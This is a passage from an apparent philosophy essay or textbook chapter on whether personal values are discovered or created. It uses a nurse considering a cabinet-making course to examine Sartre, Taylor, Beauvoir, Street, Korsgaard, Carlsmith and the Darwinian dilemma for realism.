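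If Tappolet is right, Nadia's envy gives her some initial reason to believe that the cabinet-maker's skill, or his way of working, is worth having. Müller holds that the unpleasantness of an emotion is the felt frustration of a concern, which can be a desire, an attachment or something the person values. Nadia admires the surgeon without discomfort, presumably because the surgeon's skill doesn't frustrate anything she wants for herself. Her painful envy of the cabinet-maker is therefore also evidence of a concern that was there before the feeling, though it may have been only a few days old.

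The envy could mislead her in at least three ways. First, it could rest on a false belief. Nadia might imagine that the cabinet-maker spends his days on drawers like this one, when in fact he mostly fits other people's kitchens and chases unpaid invoices. She would then be envying a life he doesn't have. His example would be no evidence that the course leads to that life, though the life itself could still be worthwhile.

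Nadia's envy could also come from her mood. If she visits after four night shifts, she may envy anyone with a daytime job. D'Arms's man learned something by retelling the story the next day, and Nadia could similarly return to the workshop after a week's rest. If the envy has gone, it probably had more to do with tiredness than with cabinetmaking, although one calm visit wouldn't prove that she has no interest in the work.

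The third possibility is that the envy fits but Nadia misidentifies what it is about. The cabinet-maker is skilled, but he also chooses his own hours, works in silence and receives letters of thanks. She might envy him for any of these. To find out which, she could imagine doing equally fine joinery in a factory, on shifts and under a supervisor, and then imagine keeping accounts from a quiet room of her own. If she envies the accountant and not the joiner, she has learned that she wants independence or quiet, which she had mistaken for a wish to practise a craft. If she envies neither, the feeling may not yet have a definite object. In that case, as Taylor would expect, the name she gives it may partly determine what she wants.

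## Radical choice and the objection that it cannot create values

Nadia has been treating her admiration and envy as evidence of what matters to her. The French existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre would say that feelings can't settle the question, because what she does next will help determine what she feels. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), first given as a lecture in 1945, he defends the strongest creation view, on which people choose their fundamental values with no prior values or reasons to guide them. His critic Charles Taylor calls this radical choice.

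### Sartre's student

Sartre contrasts human beings with a paper-knife. An artisan who makes a paper-knife already knows what it is for, so its essence comes before its existence. People who believe in a creator think of human beings the same way. Eighteenth-century atheists gave up the creator but kept the idea of a shared human nature, which Sartre considers inconsistent. If nobody designed human beings, there is no design for them to fulfil, and each person exists first and then makes herself into something by what she does. He thinks values disappear along with the design, because without God there is no "intelligible heaven" in which to find them.

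This part of the argument passes quickly over some alternatives. Kirwin's realism about Rothko's paintings doesn't require a creator, and Frankfurt looks for limits in a person's own will. But Sartre also argues that guidance would not help even if it existed, because someone would have to interpret it. If an angel orders Abraham to sacrifice his son, Abraham must still decide whether it really is an angel. In prison, Sartre met a Jesuit who had grown up poor, had an unhappy love affair and failed a military examination. The man took these failures as a sign that God wanted him to enter religious life. Sartre points out that he could instead have decided to become a carpenter or a revolutionary.

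Sartre's main example is a student who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student wanted to join the Free French Forces in England to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But his father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans and had quarrelled with his mother, who now lived only for her remaining son. He would certainly help her by staying, whereas if he left, he might get stuck in a Spanish camp or end up filling in forms in an office, and achieve nothing.

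Sartre argues that no doctrine could settle the student's choice. A Christian would tell him to love his neighbour and take the harder road, but that would not tell him whether his neighbour is his mother or a fellow soldier, or which road is harder. A follower of Kant would tell him never to treat people merely as means. If he stays with his mother, he risks treating the people who are fighting on his behalf that way, and if he goes to fight, he risks treating his mother that way.

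The student therefore decided to trust his feelings. If he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her, he would stay. Sartre asks how he could measure that love. A man may say that he loves a friend enough to give up a sum of money for him, but he can prove it only by giving up the money. Likewise, the student can prove that he loves his mother enough to stay only if he stays. If he then gives his love as the reason for staying, he is arguing in a circle. Sartre adds that it is hard to tell a real feeling from an acted one, because "feeling is formed by the deeds that one does". His advice to the student was, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

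The argument about proof concerns knowledge, and its standard of evidence is too high. Staying would be good evidence that the student loves his mother, but so would the way he has treated her up to now, or what he feels when he imagines leaving her. He can decide sensibly without proof. The claim that deeds form feelings concerns attitude and is more plausible. A year of caring for his mother might well deepen his love, and a year of fighting might deepen his patriotism, so his present feelings are a poor guide to his later ones. But deeds can strengthen a feeling without creating it.

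Sartre's emphasis on deeds is also awkward for anyone who thinks Nadia created a value during her week of thinking. He says that there is no love apart from the deeds of love, and that the genius of Proust is the totality of his works. By that standard, two years of weekend repairs count for more than anything Nadia concludes by thinking.

### Strong evaluation and Taylor's objection

Taylor criticised Sartre in the essay *Responsibility for Self* (1976), which Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). Meijer writes in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (2018) that Taylor revised the essay as *What is Human Agency?* in 1985 and has relied on its central concept ever since.

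Strong evaluation means judging one's desires as higher or lower, worthy or unworthy, and not merely as stronger or weaker. A hungry person deciding whether to have lunch now or swim first is only weighing one pleasure against another. For her, an option is good if she wants it, and she gives up one pleasure only because she can't have both at once. Someone tempted to run away may instead reject the temptation because it is cowardly, even if running away would not conflict with anything else she wants. Courage consists partly in resisting such temptations, so nobody could understand it without understanding cowardice.

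Nadia is only weighing if she compares the course fees with her savings. If she thinks that staying for the pension would be timid, or that leaving a short-staffed ward would be disloyal, she is making strong evaluations. Many personal values involve judgments of this kind, and Taylor argues that a radical choice could not produce them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The student faces a dilemma only because his mother and his country each already have a serious claim on him.
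2. If his own choice created these claims, he could end the dilemma at any moment by declaring one of them void.
3. He can't end it that way.
4. So his choice does not create the claims.
5. Someone who chooses without any prior judgment of worth either follows whatever he happens to prefer or disregards his preferences too.
6. If he follows a preference, he is only dressing it up when he calls it a judgment of worth. If he disregards his preferences, we can hardly tell his choice from a whim, or even recognise it as a choice.
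7. So a choice that rests on nothing cannot give a person strong evaluations.

Taylor supports the second premise by pointing out that if people could create serious claims by choosing, the student could give himself an agonising dilemma about whether to get an ice cream, and could then decide not to have that dilemma.

The later premises are easier to follow in a case without a conflict of duties. Suppose a man has an ailing mother, no war to fight and the chance of a holiday on the Riviera. On this theory, a radical choice must produce his judgment that he owes it to his mother to stay. But if the judgment seems more and more correct as he thinks about it, he is coming to see something rather than choosing. If he just finds himself saying it or feeling it, he hasn't chosen it either. And the thought that he owes it to her can't attract him to staying before he chooses, because on this theory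 he doesn't have that thought until he has chosen.

Taylor also thinks that Sartre relies on a value that nobody has chosen. Sartre accuses people of self-deception if they claim that their values impose themselves on them. He first says that he is only pointing out an error, but then calls people who hide from their freedom cowards. Taylor replies that this treats honesty and courage as higher than their opposites, whatever anyone chooses. Some defenders of existentialism would accept the point. Webber (2023) says in *Rethinking Existentialism* that Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir both considered human freedom objectively valuable and the foundation of all other value. If so, they did not think that people create every value by choosing.

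The fourth step establishes only that the claims exist before the choice the student faces now. They could still depend on him in other ways. Frankfurt would say that they depend on his love for his mother and his brother, which he can't stop at will. Middelkoop (2020), in *A Phenomenological Defence of Radical Re-evaluation*, sides with Taylor and takes the core of the objection to be that Sartre wrongly locates all reasons for choosing in the subject. But he thinks Taylor's position needs many arguments that Taylor leaves out. By 1989, as Meijer reports, Taylor was describing strong evaluations as involving standards independent of our desires and inclinations as well as our choices, but the student's dilemma is evidence only of independence from his present choice.

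### The original project and the work of art

Sartre can use this gap. In the lecture, he says that a wish to marry or join a party probably manifests "a prior and more spontaneous decision". In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), he traces such decisions to an original project, the basic direction a person gives her life.

According to Webber, a person's projects form a hierarchical network, and the values at the heart of her projects determine what she experiences as a reason. Someone who values conforming to other people's expectations experiences a "keep off the grass" sign as a reason to stay off the grass, while someone who values disobeying authority experiences the same sign as a reason to walk on it. The student could then feel both claims because he has long pursued the projects of a devoted son and a loyal brother. He created the claims through those projects, not through the choice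 he faces now, and to cancel one he would have to change much else in his life.

This is a good reply to the second premise, but Sartre's early theory limits how far he can use it. On Webber's account, that theory gives projects no inertia. They persist only because the person goes on endorsing them, and a person who genuinely intends to change them can do so, even if that means transforming the whole network of projects. So the student could still end his dilemma immediately if he were willing to become a very different person.

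The original project also moves the problem about whims back to childhood. If a child chose the project for no reason, it was a whim, and if he grew into it without deciding anything, it is hard to see why we should call it a choice. Webber argues that an explicit decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for commitment. Most people have never decided to stay alive, yet this project affects what they see as dangerous. A gambler may sincerely decide to give up gambling and then place a bet at the next opportunity. Webber concludes that Sartre's early theory can't explain what commitment is.

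Sartre has a better answer to the charge that such choices are mere caprice. He distinguishes his view from the novelist André Gide's idea of a gratuitous act, which he considers pure caprice. The student can't avoid responding to his situation, since he is already staying with his mother while he decides whether to stay. Sartre then compares moral choice to making art. Nobody asks what picture a painter ought to paint, and nobody calls a Picasso painting irresponsible because he followed no rules set in advance. The picture's values appear in its coherence and in the relation between what the painter wanted to create and the finished work.

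This explains how a choice could rest on no rule and still not be a whim. Suppose Nadia is designing a chair. Nothing obliges her to curve the front legs, but once she has curved them, a straight back may look wrong. She has given herself a standard that she can fail to meet. Similarly, if the student stays, he may come to live by a standard of devotion, which he would fail to meet if he spent the war sulking in his room.

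But Nadia already wants the parts of a chair to suit each other and the chair to be fit to sit on, so she has used older standards to make a new one. Anyone who judges a life by its coherence likewise needs a reason to value coherence, especially since a life of petty revenge could be coherent. The comparison also fits Nadia's choice better than the student's. A painter owes nothing to an unpainted picture, whereas the student's mother will suffer if he leaves. Sartre blurs this difference by saying that a person who chooses for himself chooses for everyone, so that a man who marries commits all humanity to monogamy. This is hard to believe about personal values. Nadia can devote a year to furniture without wanting her colleague to give up the choir, and few painters want everyone else to paint the same picture.

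### Beauvoir on how projects gain weight

Beauvoir, as Webber reads her, thought that a project gains influence and inertia the longer a person pursues it. Webber calls this process sedimentation, though Beauvoir didn't use the word. In *The Second Sex* (1949), she describes how it makes girls into women. Children form aims of their own, but adults encourage girls to be pleasing and discourage them from climbing trees. A girl wants her projects to succeed, so she tends to keep those that other people support and drop those they frustrate. After many years, the aims she keeps shape what she notices and how she immediately reacts. She can reject them as an adult, but to get rid of them she has to act repeatedly on contrary values while the old ones gradually lose their influence.

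Webber illustrates this with Chantal, a teacher in Beauvoir's early story collection *When Things of the Spirit Come First*. Chantal has rejected her strict Catholic upbringing and wants to treat her students as equals and help them live freely. But it annoys her when a student treats her as an equal. When a student badly needs help that conflicts with the values Chantal grew up with, the request disgusts her.

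Beauvoir's view gives existentialists their best answer to Taylor's second premise. If the student's devotion to his mother built up over years of acting as her son, his own past choices could have helped to create her hold on him, even though he couldn't end it with a single decision. Beauvoir's view also explains why the gambler's resolution isn't yet a commitment, because committing to a project means continuing to do the things that engrain it. According to Webber, Sartre adopted this view in the essay *Black Orpheus* (1948), after reading an anthology of poems by Black French-speaking writers. The poets expressed an inherited outlook that they found in themselves and could abandon only with sustained effort. Sartre could not have discovered this by examining only his own experience.

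Kirkpatrick (2024), in *Rethinking Beauvoir*, questions Webber's use of literature, especially Beauvoir's novel *She Came to Stay*. Jesse Prinz takes Beauvoir to think that people can't even imagine having values other than their engrained ones. Webber disagrees, because Chantal both imagines other values and prefers them. The reply to Taylor can succeed even if Webber misreads Beauvoir, but it requires that values build up in the way he describes, and a short story is weak evidence of that.

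Even if they do, the reply defends creation by giving up radical choice, which is choice on the basis of nothing. Beauvoir's children choose under the influence of rewards, punishments and the aims they already have. She writes that a girl's vocation is "imperiously breathed into her from the first years of her life".

The weight a value has in someone's life also differs from its authority over her. Chantal's old values still move her, but she doesn't think they should. Sedimentation explains why the student still feels bound by his mother's claim, but not whether she really has one. Suppose he joined the Free French, ignored her letters for five years and stopped caring about her. Most of us would say that he had become callous, not that she had lost her claim on him. Taylor seems right that her claim doesn't depend on what the student has made of himself. This is much less clear for craft.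 If Nadia stopped repairing chairs and after five years no longer missed it, she might have lost something good, but she would hardly be failing to answer a claim.

### What a choice can still do

Taylor rejects only part of the existentialist picture. He says that a radical choice *between* strong evaluations is quite conceivable, but he can't make sense of a radical choice *of* them. He accepts that the student, as Sartre describes him, has no language for saying why one claim is better than the other and simply has to pick one.

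So choice can at least rank values. If the student stays with his mother, he may reasonably regret not fighting, and this regret makes sense only if the other claim still holds after his choice. But if, until he chose, nothing settled which claim came first, as Kirwin would allow in some cases, then his choice makes it true that devotion to his mother comes first in his life. He has created the priority, though not the two values he ranks. If Beauvoir is right, he will give that devotion more weight each year he acts on it.

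A person can also choose to take up a value she didn't particularly care about before. Nadia might join her colleague's choir only because she is free on Tuesdays. If five years later she minds missing a rehearsal, she has a value she would not have had without that choice. But joining didn't make singing worthwhile. Either it already was, as a realist would say, or it became worthwhile for her as she came to care about it.

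## Theories on which valuing makes things valuable

Theories on which valuing makes things valuable must explain how caring about singing could make it worthwhile for Nadia. The simplest explanation is that whatever a person thinks worthwhile is worthwhile for her. But then she could never be wrong about it, and people often seem to be. Constructivism allows for error because it makes worth depend on what follows from all her evaluative attitudes taken together, and she may not have noticed everything that follows.

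The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* traces the current debate largely to the political philosopher John Rawls, who considered the view that there are no moral facts apart from the procedure for constructing principles of justice. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains the idea with Rawls's example of gambling. If several people make a series of fair bets, any resulting distribution of the money is fair. Nobody can check the result against an independent standard, because only the procedure makes it fair.

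### Street's Humean constructivism

Rawls relied on assumptions about freedom and equality that he did not construct, whereas Sharon Street wants a theory that covers every reason a person has and leaves no values for another theory to explain. *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (Street 2010) defines constructivism by what follows from the practical point of view, that of someone who values things. In an earlier paper, which Greif quotes, Street says that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if the judgment that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons. Non-evaluative facts also count in this scrutiny, including those she doesn't know.

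Scrutiny requires rules. Street denies that there are independent truths about what people ought to do, so she says that the rules are part of the concept of valuing, much as having a child is part of the concept of being a parent. Suppose Joe says he absolutely must be home by midnight. He knows that only the last train will get him there, but thinks, with this fully in mind, that he has no reason at all to catch it. On Street's view, Joe hasn't really judged that he must be home, so his problem isn't that he has judged badly about his reasons.

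Street's example of an ordinary mistake is Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. She does have a reason, because a calculator would help her count. Street also imagines two simple creatures, one that values only its survival and one that values only its death. A poisonous plant gives the first a reason to leave it alone and the second a reason to eat it. Neither creature is wrong about its basic value, because neither has any other value to judge it by. Street calls her constructivism Humean because she thinks there are no particular values that follow from every valuer's standpoint.

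### A formal version, applied to Nadia

Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, think that Street's definition contains a slip. When Ann deliberates, she thinks about grass and calculators, not about her own reasons. What follows from her point of view is therefore a plan, "to buy a calculator", and not the claim that Ann has a reason to buy one. They put a person's plans and beliefs into a set, U, and define "ought" by what follows from it:

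S ought to do X ↔ the plan "to do X" follows from U.

A plan follows from U if S carries it out in every possible situation in which all the beliefs in U are true and she carries out all the plans in U. Having a reason is weaker. S has a reason to do X if doing X makes something she values more probable:

Pr(what S values | S does X) > Pr(what S values).

Someone who wants to reach Amarillo, far to the north, has a reason to start walking, because walking makes arriving slightly more likely. But if driving is by far the best way to get there, he ought to drive.

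Suppose that Nadia's set contains two plans and two beliefs:

- to learn to make furniture that lasts
- to stay out of debt
- the course is the only way she can learn this
- a year on the course would put her in debt

Nadia can't carry out both plans if both beliefs are true, so no possible situation fits the whole set. The strict definition then fails because it trivially implies that she ought to carry out any plan, including enrolling, refusing and painting the ward green. To avoid this, Schwartz and Velasco also offer a looser version. They assume that deliberation involves roughly ranking options by how well each satisfies the person's values, and say that the person ought to do whatever all the top-ranked options have in common. If enrolling and refusing tie for first place, Nadia ought to do one or the other, but neither in particular.

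Now suppose her last belief is false, because the college offers a bursary she hasn't read about. On Street's version the facts count, so Nadia ought to enrol even while she is writing her refusal. Schwartz and Velasco count beliefs instead, so the false belief stays in the set and still weighs against the course. If Nadia found out about the bursary, she would probably say she had nearly turned down something she already had good reason to accept, which fits better with Street's version.

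Nadia could also make an evaluative mistake. Suppose she thinks leaving a profession for a trade would be a step down, but she has never thought less of the porters and care assistants on her ward, and it angers her when doctors do. Her judgment about trades doesn't hold up when checked against her other judgments, so on Street's theory it is false. If she had always despised manual work, and had no other attitudes that counted against doing so, the same judgment would have been true for her.

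### Korsgaard's argument that everyone must value humanity

Christine Korsgaard defends a Kantian constructivism, on which at least one value does follow from every standpoint. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) runs roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them, so they need reasons.
2. They get reasons from their practical identities, which are descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a nurse or someone's sister.
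3. Nadia could give up almost any one of these identities, but without any she would have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs an identity because she is human, in the sense of being a creature that has to act for reasons. So if she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must value her own humanity.
5. Reasons are not private to one person, so she must value humanity in other people too.

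If the argument works, a cruel person contradicts something he accepts whenever he acts for a reason. But the fourth step is doubtful. Medicines are worth having only because people fall ill, and Nadia can value medicines without valuing illness. Korsgaard would answer that humanity is more than a background condition, because people give their ends worth by choosing them and must therefore regard themselves as having a special status. Someone could accept that and still reject the fifth step by valuing only his own humanity. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public by nature, as the meanings of words are. But two people can understand each other's reasons without sharing them, as chess opponents do.

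In *Applications in Metaethics*, Berker (2013) claims that Street misreads Korsgaard by presenting the disagreement as one about whether Kantian morality withstands scrutiny from every perspective. The difference matters less for personal values, because Korsgaard's argument might show that Nadia must respect her patients but could hardly show whether she should prefer nursing to furniture.

### The Darwinian dilemma

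Street's best-known argument against realism, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Most people think they have reason to stay alive, to put their own children before strangers and to return favours. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. Street thinks the influence was indirect. Selection acted on simple motivational tendencies, some of which we seem to share with chimpanzees, and these tendencies then shaped our considered judgments. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt called upon to kill other males' offspring, and our considered values would have been different too. She admits the evolutionary details are speculative, and makes her argument conditional on them.

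A realist has to explain how the selection pressures that shaped our values relate to the independent truths about value. If they are unrelated, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would arrive only by an extraordinary coincidence. The realist may say that reflection has corrected our values. Street replies that we can assess some of our values only by relying on others, which selection has also influenced.

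The realist can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value. Street treats this "tracking account" as a scientific hypothesis and argues that a simpler one is better. Parents who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore left more descendants. This explanation works whether or not the judgment is true. It also covers tendencies that many of us now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of our own group. The tracking account can't explain those tendencies as the result of grasping the truth. It also isn't obvious how noticing an independent value would help a creature survive, as noticing a fire obviously does.

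Constructivists don't face the dilemma, because they think the truth about what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, however people came to have them. Natural selection is one of many causes of those attitudes.

In perhaps the most influential realist reply, David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, he argues, selection pushed us towards the truth by pushing us to value survival and what promotes it, even though the truth played no part in the process. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that realists can accept one horn of the dilemma if a certain normative claim is true, and the other if it is false. He concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about knowledge.

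Street's defenders can object that Enoch assumes the kind of judgment that is in doubt. Realists answer that nobody can defend a way of knowing without relying on it, since we also use our eyes to find out how well we see. But tests of eyesight can show that we see badly, and sometimes do. Enoch's reasoning, by contrast, seems to reassure anyone who uses it, whatever their values. Intelligent lions could assume that killing rivals' cubs is good, and conclude that selection had luckily led them to see this. Enoch would say that their assumption is false and ours is true, but the lions would say the reverse. Enoch's reply can therefore reassure only people who already trust their values, though this doesn't show that realism is false.

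Other realists defend tracking. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation fail, so the relation is less implausible than most philosophers assume. Berker's *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes another common response, that the argument proves too much. If it refutes realism about reasons for acting, it also refutes realism about reasons for believing, and it seems absurd that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street accepts this consequence and, as Greif reports, also gives a constructivist account of reasons for belief. But she has said that constructivism is true from every point of view, and *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* argues that the two claims are inconsistent.

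Pain looks like the best case for realism, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street replies that if a sensation can count as pain even when the person enjoys it, then it is not plausible that the sensation itself gives her a reason to stop it. If it counts as pain only when she feels an unreflective urge to be rid of it, then its badness depends on that attitude. But a realist can accept this second conclusion if she claims only that pain is bad independently of what people believe or judge. The two sides may then disagree mainly about whether to call an unreflective urge an evaluative attitude.

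The Darwinian argument is harder to apply to craft, since presumably nobody evolved a specific liking for dovetail joints. But Street says that any sufficiently extensive cause of our values could raise the same problem if we can explain its effects without mentioning independent values. Nadia's two years of repairs are such a cause. Kirwin would say that the repairs trained her to see something good. This is a more natural tracking story than any about our remote ancestors, since practice does teach people to notice things. Street could accept that Nadia learned to notice tight joints and well-matched grain, but deny that we need their goodness to explain why she came to like them.

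### Coherent people with appalling aims

The usual objection to Humean constructivism is that it allows someone to have terrible values without making a mistake. Allan Gibbard's example is an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. Greif points out that if Caligula has his facts right and none of his other values conflict with this one, then on Street's theory he has most reason to torture people. Greif concludes that constructivism is simply a form of relativism about individuals.

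Street accepts that such people are possible. She devoted a 2009 paper to what she called ideally coherent eccentrics, including Derek Parfit's character who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. A constructivist can add that hardly anyone is like Caligula. Most cruel people also want to think well of themselves, or love somebody, and their cruelty may not survive scrutiny in light of those attitudes. The rest of us can still have excellent reasons, given our own values, to call Caligula cruel and to stop him. But a constructivist can't say that he overlooks a reason he has to stop. Many people find that unbelievable, and these answers don't remove the difficulty.

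The objection is much weaker against constructivism that covers only personal values. If Ann knows all the relevant facts and still wants to count grass, it is less clear that she is making a mistake. A philosopher could be a constructivist about how to spend a weekend and a realist about torture. That philosopher would need to explain why there are two kinds of worth, as Schroeder's opponents had to explain two kinds of reason. She also could no longer use the Darwinian dilemma against realism in general.

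Greif also imagines a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who deeply regrets his past. If nothing in the man's old values counted against his racism, and he had no relevant facts wrong, then on a constructivist view he had no reason at the time to leave. Greif infers that his regret would be a mistake. A constructivist could reply that the man's present values give him reason to regret what he did, even though his earlier values gave him no reason to act differently. But someone who regrets having joined the Klan usually thinks that he should not have joined, and this reply implies that he is wrong.

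### What counts as valuing

Berker raises a different problem. Street equates valuing something with judging it valuable, and judging it valuable with judging that one has reason to promote it. If Kubala is right that Rafael can value football while denying that it has any value, Rafael is a counterexample. If only his judgments count, his standpoint gives him no reason to watch the next match. That seems wrong, since he would miss something he cares about if he skipped it.

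The obvious remedy is to include other attitudes. In the 2006 paper, Street counts desires and unreflective tendencies as evaluative attitudes. Nadia's pleasure at the workbench could then help to settle what is worth doing, even if she has never judged that craft matters. But it is harder to say what follows from a feeling than from a judgment. Someone who judges that she must be home by midnight, and sees no reason to take the only means of getting there, seems not to have understood her own judgment. There is no such misunderstanding if she feels a pang of pleasure at a well-made joint but sees no reason to buy a chisel. A constructivist who includes feelings therefore needs further rules for interpreting them, which the concept of judgment doesn't supply.

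### Whether constructivism assumes norms of its own

R. Jay Wallace asks what gives the rules of scrutiny their authority. If they come from the person's own values, they seem too contingent. If they are unexplained truths about what people ought to do, constructivism hasn't explained all such truths. If they are not normative, it is unclear why anyone should follow them. Schwartz and Velasco hold that the rules are not normative. In their view, whether a plan follows from a set is a fact about possible situations, like a fact of logic, and someone who says Nadia ought to enrol is reporting that fact. They compare her with someone who reasons from premises to a conclusion. He doesn't need an extra premise that he should accept whatever follows, and if he did, he would need another premise that he should obey that one.

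This seems right about the rules, but Berker finds an assumption elsewhere. Suppose Nadia judges that her brother must get to Leeds today, and that the train is the only way. It follows from her judgments that he has a reason to catch the train, but he may not have one, since he may have no need to be in Leeds. So we need a further premise to move from "this follows from Nadia's judgments" to "this is true". When the judgments are about Nadia herself, the premise is that a person's own judgments determine her own reasons. Berker thinks this premise may be correct, but that it is a substantive claim about reasons and not part of the concept of valuing.

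He finds another assumption in the way Street handles conflicts. Beth thinks she has conclusive reason both to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and to live a long life. She has a fatal peanut allergy and doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts. Street gives priority to whichever judgment is more deeply Beth's, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is among her other judgments. This priority gives the sensible answer about the chili, but it doesn't follow from what valuing is, as Greif also argues. A smoker who cares more about his health than about cigarettes, and lights one anyway, is still valuing something, though perhaps badly.

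Street could concede both points and still hold that worth depends on attitudes. But she could no longer claim that her theory makes no evaluative assumptions, and she would have to defend the authority of a person's deepest values as an attractive idea in its own right.

Greif also argues that the theory can't distinguish disregarding a value from ceasing to hold it. Suppose the smoker sees that his values favour giving up, says "To hell with it!" and carries on smoking. He may be giving his health too little weight, or he may have stopped valuing it so much, in which case he is no longer making a mistake. A constructivist could reply that the two cases have different consequences. If the man still winces at every cough and hides the packet from his daughter, he probably hasn't changed his values. But this reply works only if a person can disregard a value and still hold it, which Frankfurt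 and Beauvoir accept but Sartre, in his early theory, denies.

### What an improved self would value

Nadia's present attitudes may be a poor guide even when they fit together. She might be tired, misinformed or trying to impress a friend. Many philosophers therefore appeal to the attitudes she would have in better conditions. Peter Railton, for example, holds roughly that a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she had full information. The general view, idealising subjectivism, is this:

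X is valuable for Nadia ↔ Nadia would value X after the right kind of improvement.

As in the endorsement test, the order of determination matters: on this view, X is valuable because the improved Nadia would value it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was drawn to this view, but came to think that it can't provide an authoritative standard. One of his objections is that it is circular. An idealising subjectivist has to say which changes would improve Nadia and which would only alter her. The subjectivist can't choose the changes that lead to the correct values, because on this view the procedure is what makes values correct. The subjectivist could choose the procedure based on Nadia's present attitudes, but those may be confused or in conflict, which is why Nadia needed improving. Basing the choice on her improved attitudes requires already knowing what counts as improvement. It also isn't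 enough that the improved Nadia would approve of the procedure, because if someone brainwashed her into caring only about money, she might well be grateful.

Carlsmith also worries that the answer is indeterminate, because what a person comes to value often depends on the order of her experiences. If one version of Nadia started with a year in a workshop and another with a year running a hospice, they might still disagree after both had learned everything. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it can't easily say whether reading it would teach him something or corrupt him. Full information makes the problem worse, because a being who could hold it all in mind would be so unlike Nadia that it is unclear why its preferences should bind her.

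He takes the reply seriously that different procedures might converge, or that some vagueness is harmless. Perhaps none of the improved Nadias would want to torture cats, and she could rely on that even if they disagreed about joinery. This reply seems good for easy cases, but it helps least with the choice Nadia most wants to settle, between nursing and craft, because a sensible version of her might put either first.

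The remaining problem, passivity, would arise even if the procedure gave one answer. Suppose Nadia should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, she should do whatever she would do in her present position. If she tries to decide by asking what she should do, she reasons in a circle, because what she should do depends on what she would decide. At some point she has to choose without trying to match a further standard. Some versions of the theory avoid this exact circle by appealing to desires, which can arise without a decision. But Carlsmith thinks the circle reveals the general mistake of treating one's hypothetical self as an authority to obey.

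He concludes that this kind of subjectivism has to be more like existentialism. Nadia can consult her possible selves as advisers, but she has to decide how far to trust them. She could reject even a self that every procedure led to, if that self turned out to be cruel. At some point she must create herself rather than rely on facts about what she would become. Carlsmith says he hasn't fully worked out how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary. Taylor's objection to radical choice would apply if Nadia chose with no values at all. But she already cares about craft, her colleagues and staying out of debt, and she is deciding which of these will shape the person she becomes.

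### What a constructivist can still discover

Carlsmith's argument does not make every question about worth a matter of choice. According to Schwartz and Velasco, Street compares her theory with baseball. Whether a runner is safe at second base depends on what happened and on the rules. People made the rules, and there would be no such thing as being safe without them. But nobody decided that this runner was safe, and an umpire can get it wrong.

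Nadia's relation to her values is somewhat like the umpire's relation to the rules of baseball. If Street is right, furniture-making is worth a year of Nadia's life only because of what she cares about. She can still discover that it is worth a year, by learning about the bursary or by noticing that she has never really looked down on manual work. The answer depended on her, but it was there before she asked. Unlike the rules of baseball, though, her attitudes might change while she is consulting them. They may also fail to settle whether craft or nursing comes first, in which case she has nothing to discover until she gives one of them more weight.

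## How putting values into words partly makes them

Nadia's attitudes might change as she consults them, because she usually has to put them into words. On Sunday evenings before an early shift, she feels restless and thinks about the college. At first she calls this a wish for freedom. Then a friend asks whether she is running away from the ward. If Nadia comes to agree, her feelings may change too, since people are more often ashamed of wanting to run away than of wanting to be free.

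Taylor would explain such a change with his claim that human beings are self-interpreting animals, whose feelings and cares depend partly on how they understand them. In the essay *Self-interpreting animals* (1985), he traces the idea through the philosophers Wilhelm Dilthey, Martin Heidegger and Hans-Georg Gadamer. He adds that, despite all this discussion, it may still be unclear what the idea means and how to show that it is true.

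### From an unclear feeling to a description

Taylor uses "articulation" to mean putting into words something a person feels or cares about that was previously unclear to her. In a passage that Carrigan (2013) quotes in *So what is it I'm trying to say exactly?*, Taylor contrasts articulation with simple description. For Taylor, calling a table brown or a line of mountains jagged changes neither the thing nor how it appears to us, but trying to formulate something confused shapes a person's sense of what she wants or holds important. Carrigan recognised this process from writing up his doctorate, when he became clear about what he was trying to say by repeatedly trying to say it.

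Nadia might start with an unclear sense that something matters. Taylor thinks any living agent already experiences her situation as meaning something to her, which he calls a "proto-interpretation", so Nadia's restlessness has some meaning before she names it. When she tries the word "freedom", she starts to notice the rota and the manager who has to approve her leave, and her restlessness turns into resentment at being told what to do. When her friend then suggests "flight", Nadia tests the word against this resentment as well as her original restlessness, because each description changes what the next one has to fit.

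Nadia's feelings also depend on the other words she knows. Taylor argues that feelings, like words, get their meaning from what they contrast with. If her only word for leaving a job were "quitting", she would find it hard to feel the difference between moving on from nursing and abandoning it.

Taylor gives an example of such a change in a passage from his book *Cosmic Connections* that Carrigan quotes in *Seeing my response under the new description allows me to experience it*. A man is angry about what someone did and takes his anger for moral indignation. He then realises that the other person's action disturbed him because it made his own inaction look bad, so his anger was closer to wounded pride. His feelings "re-gestalt" (reorganise themselves), or they may begin to conflict. He may already have had an inkling of his motive, but he feels fully appalled at himself only when he applies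 the new description.

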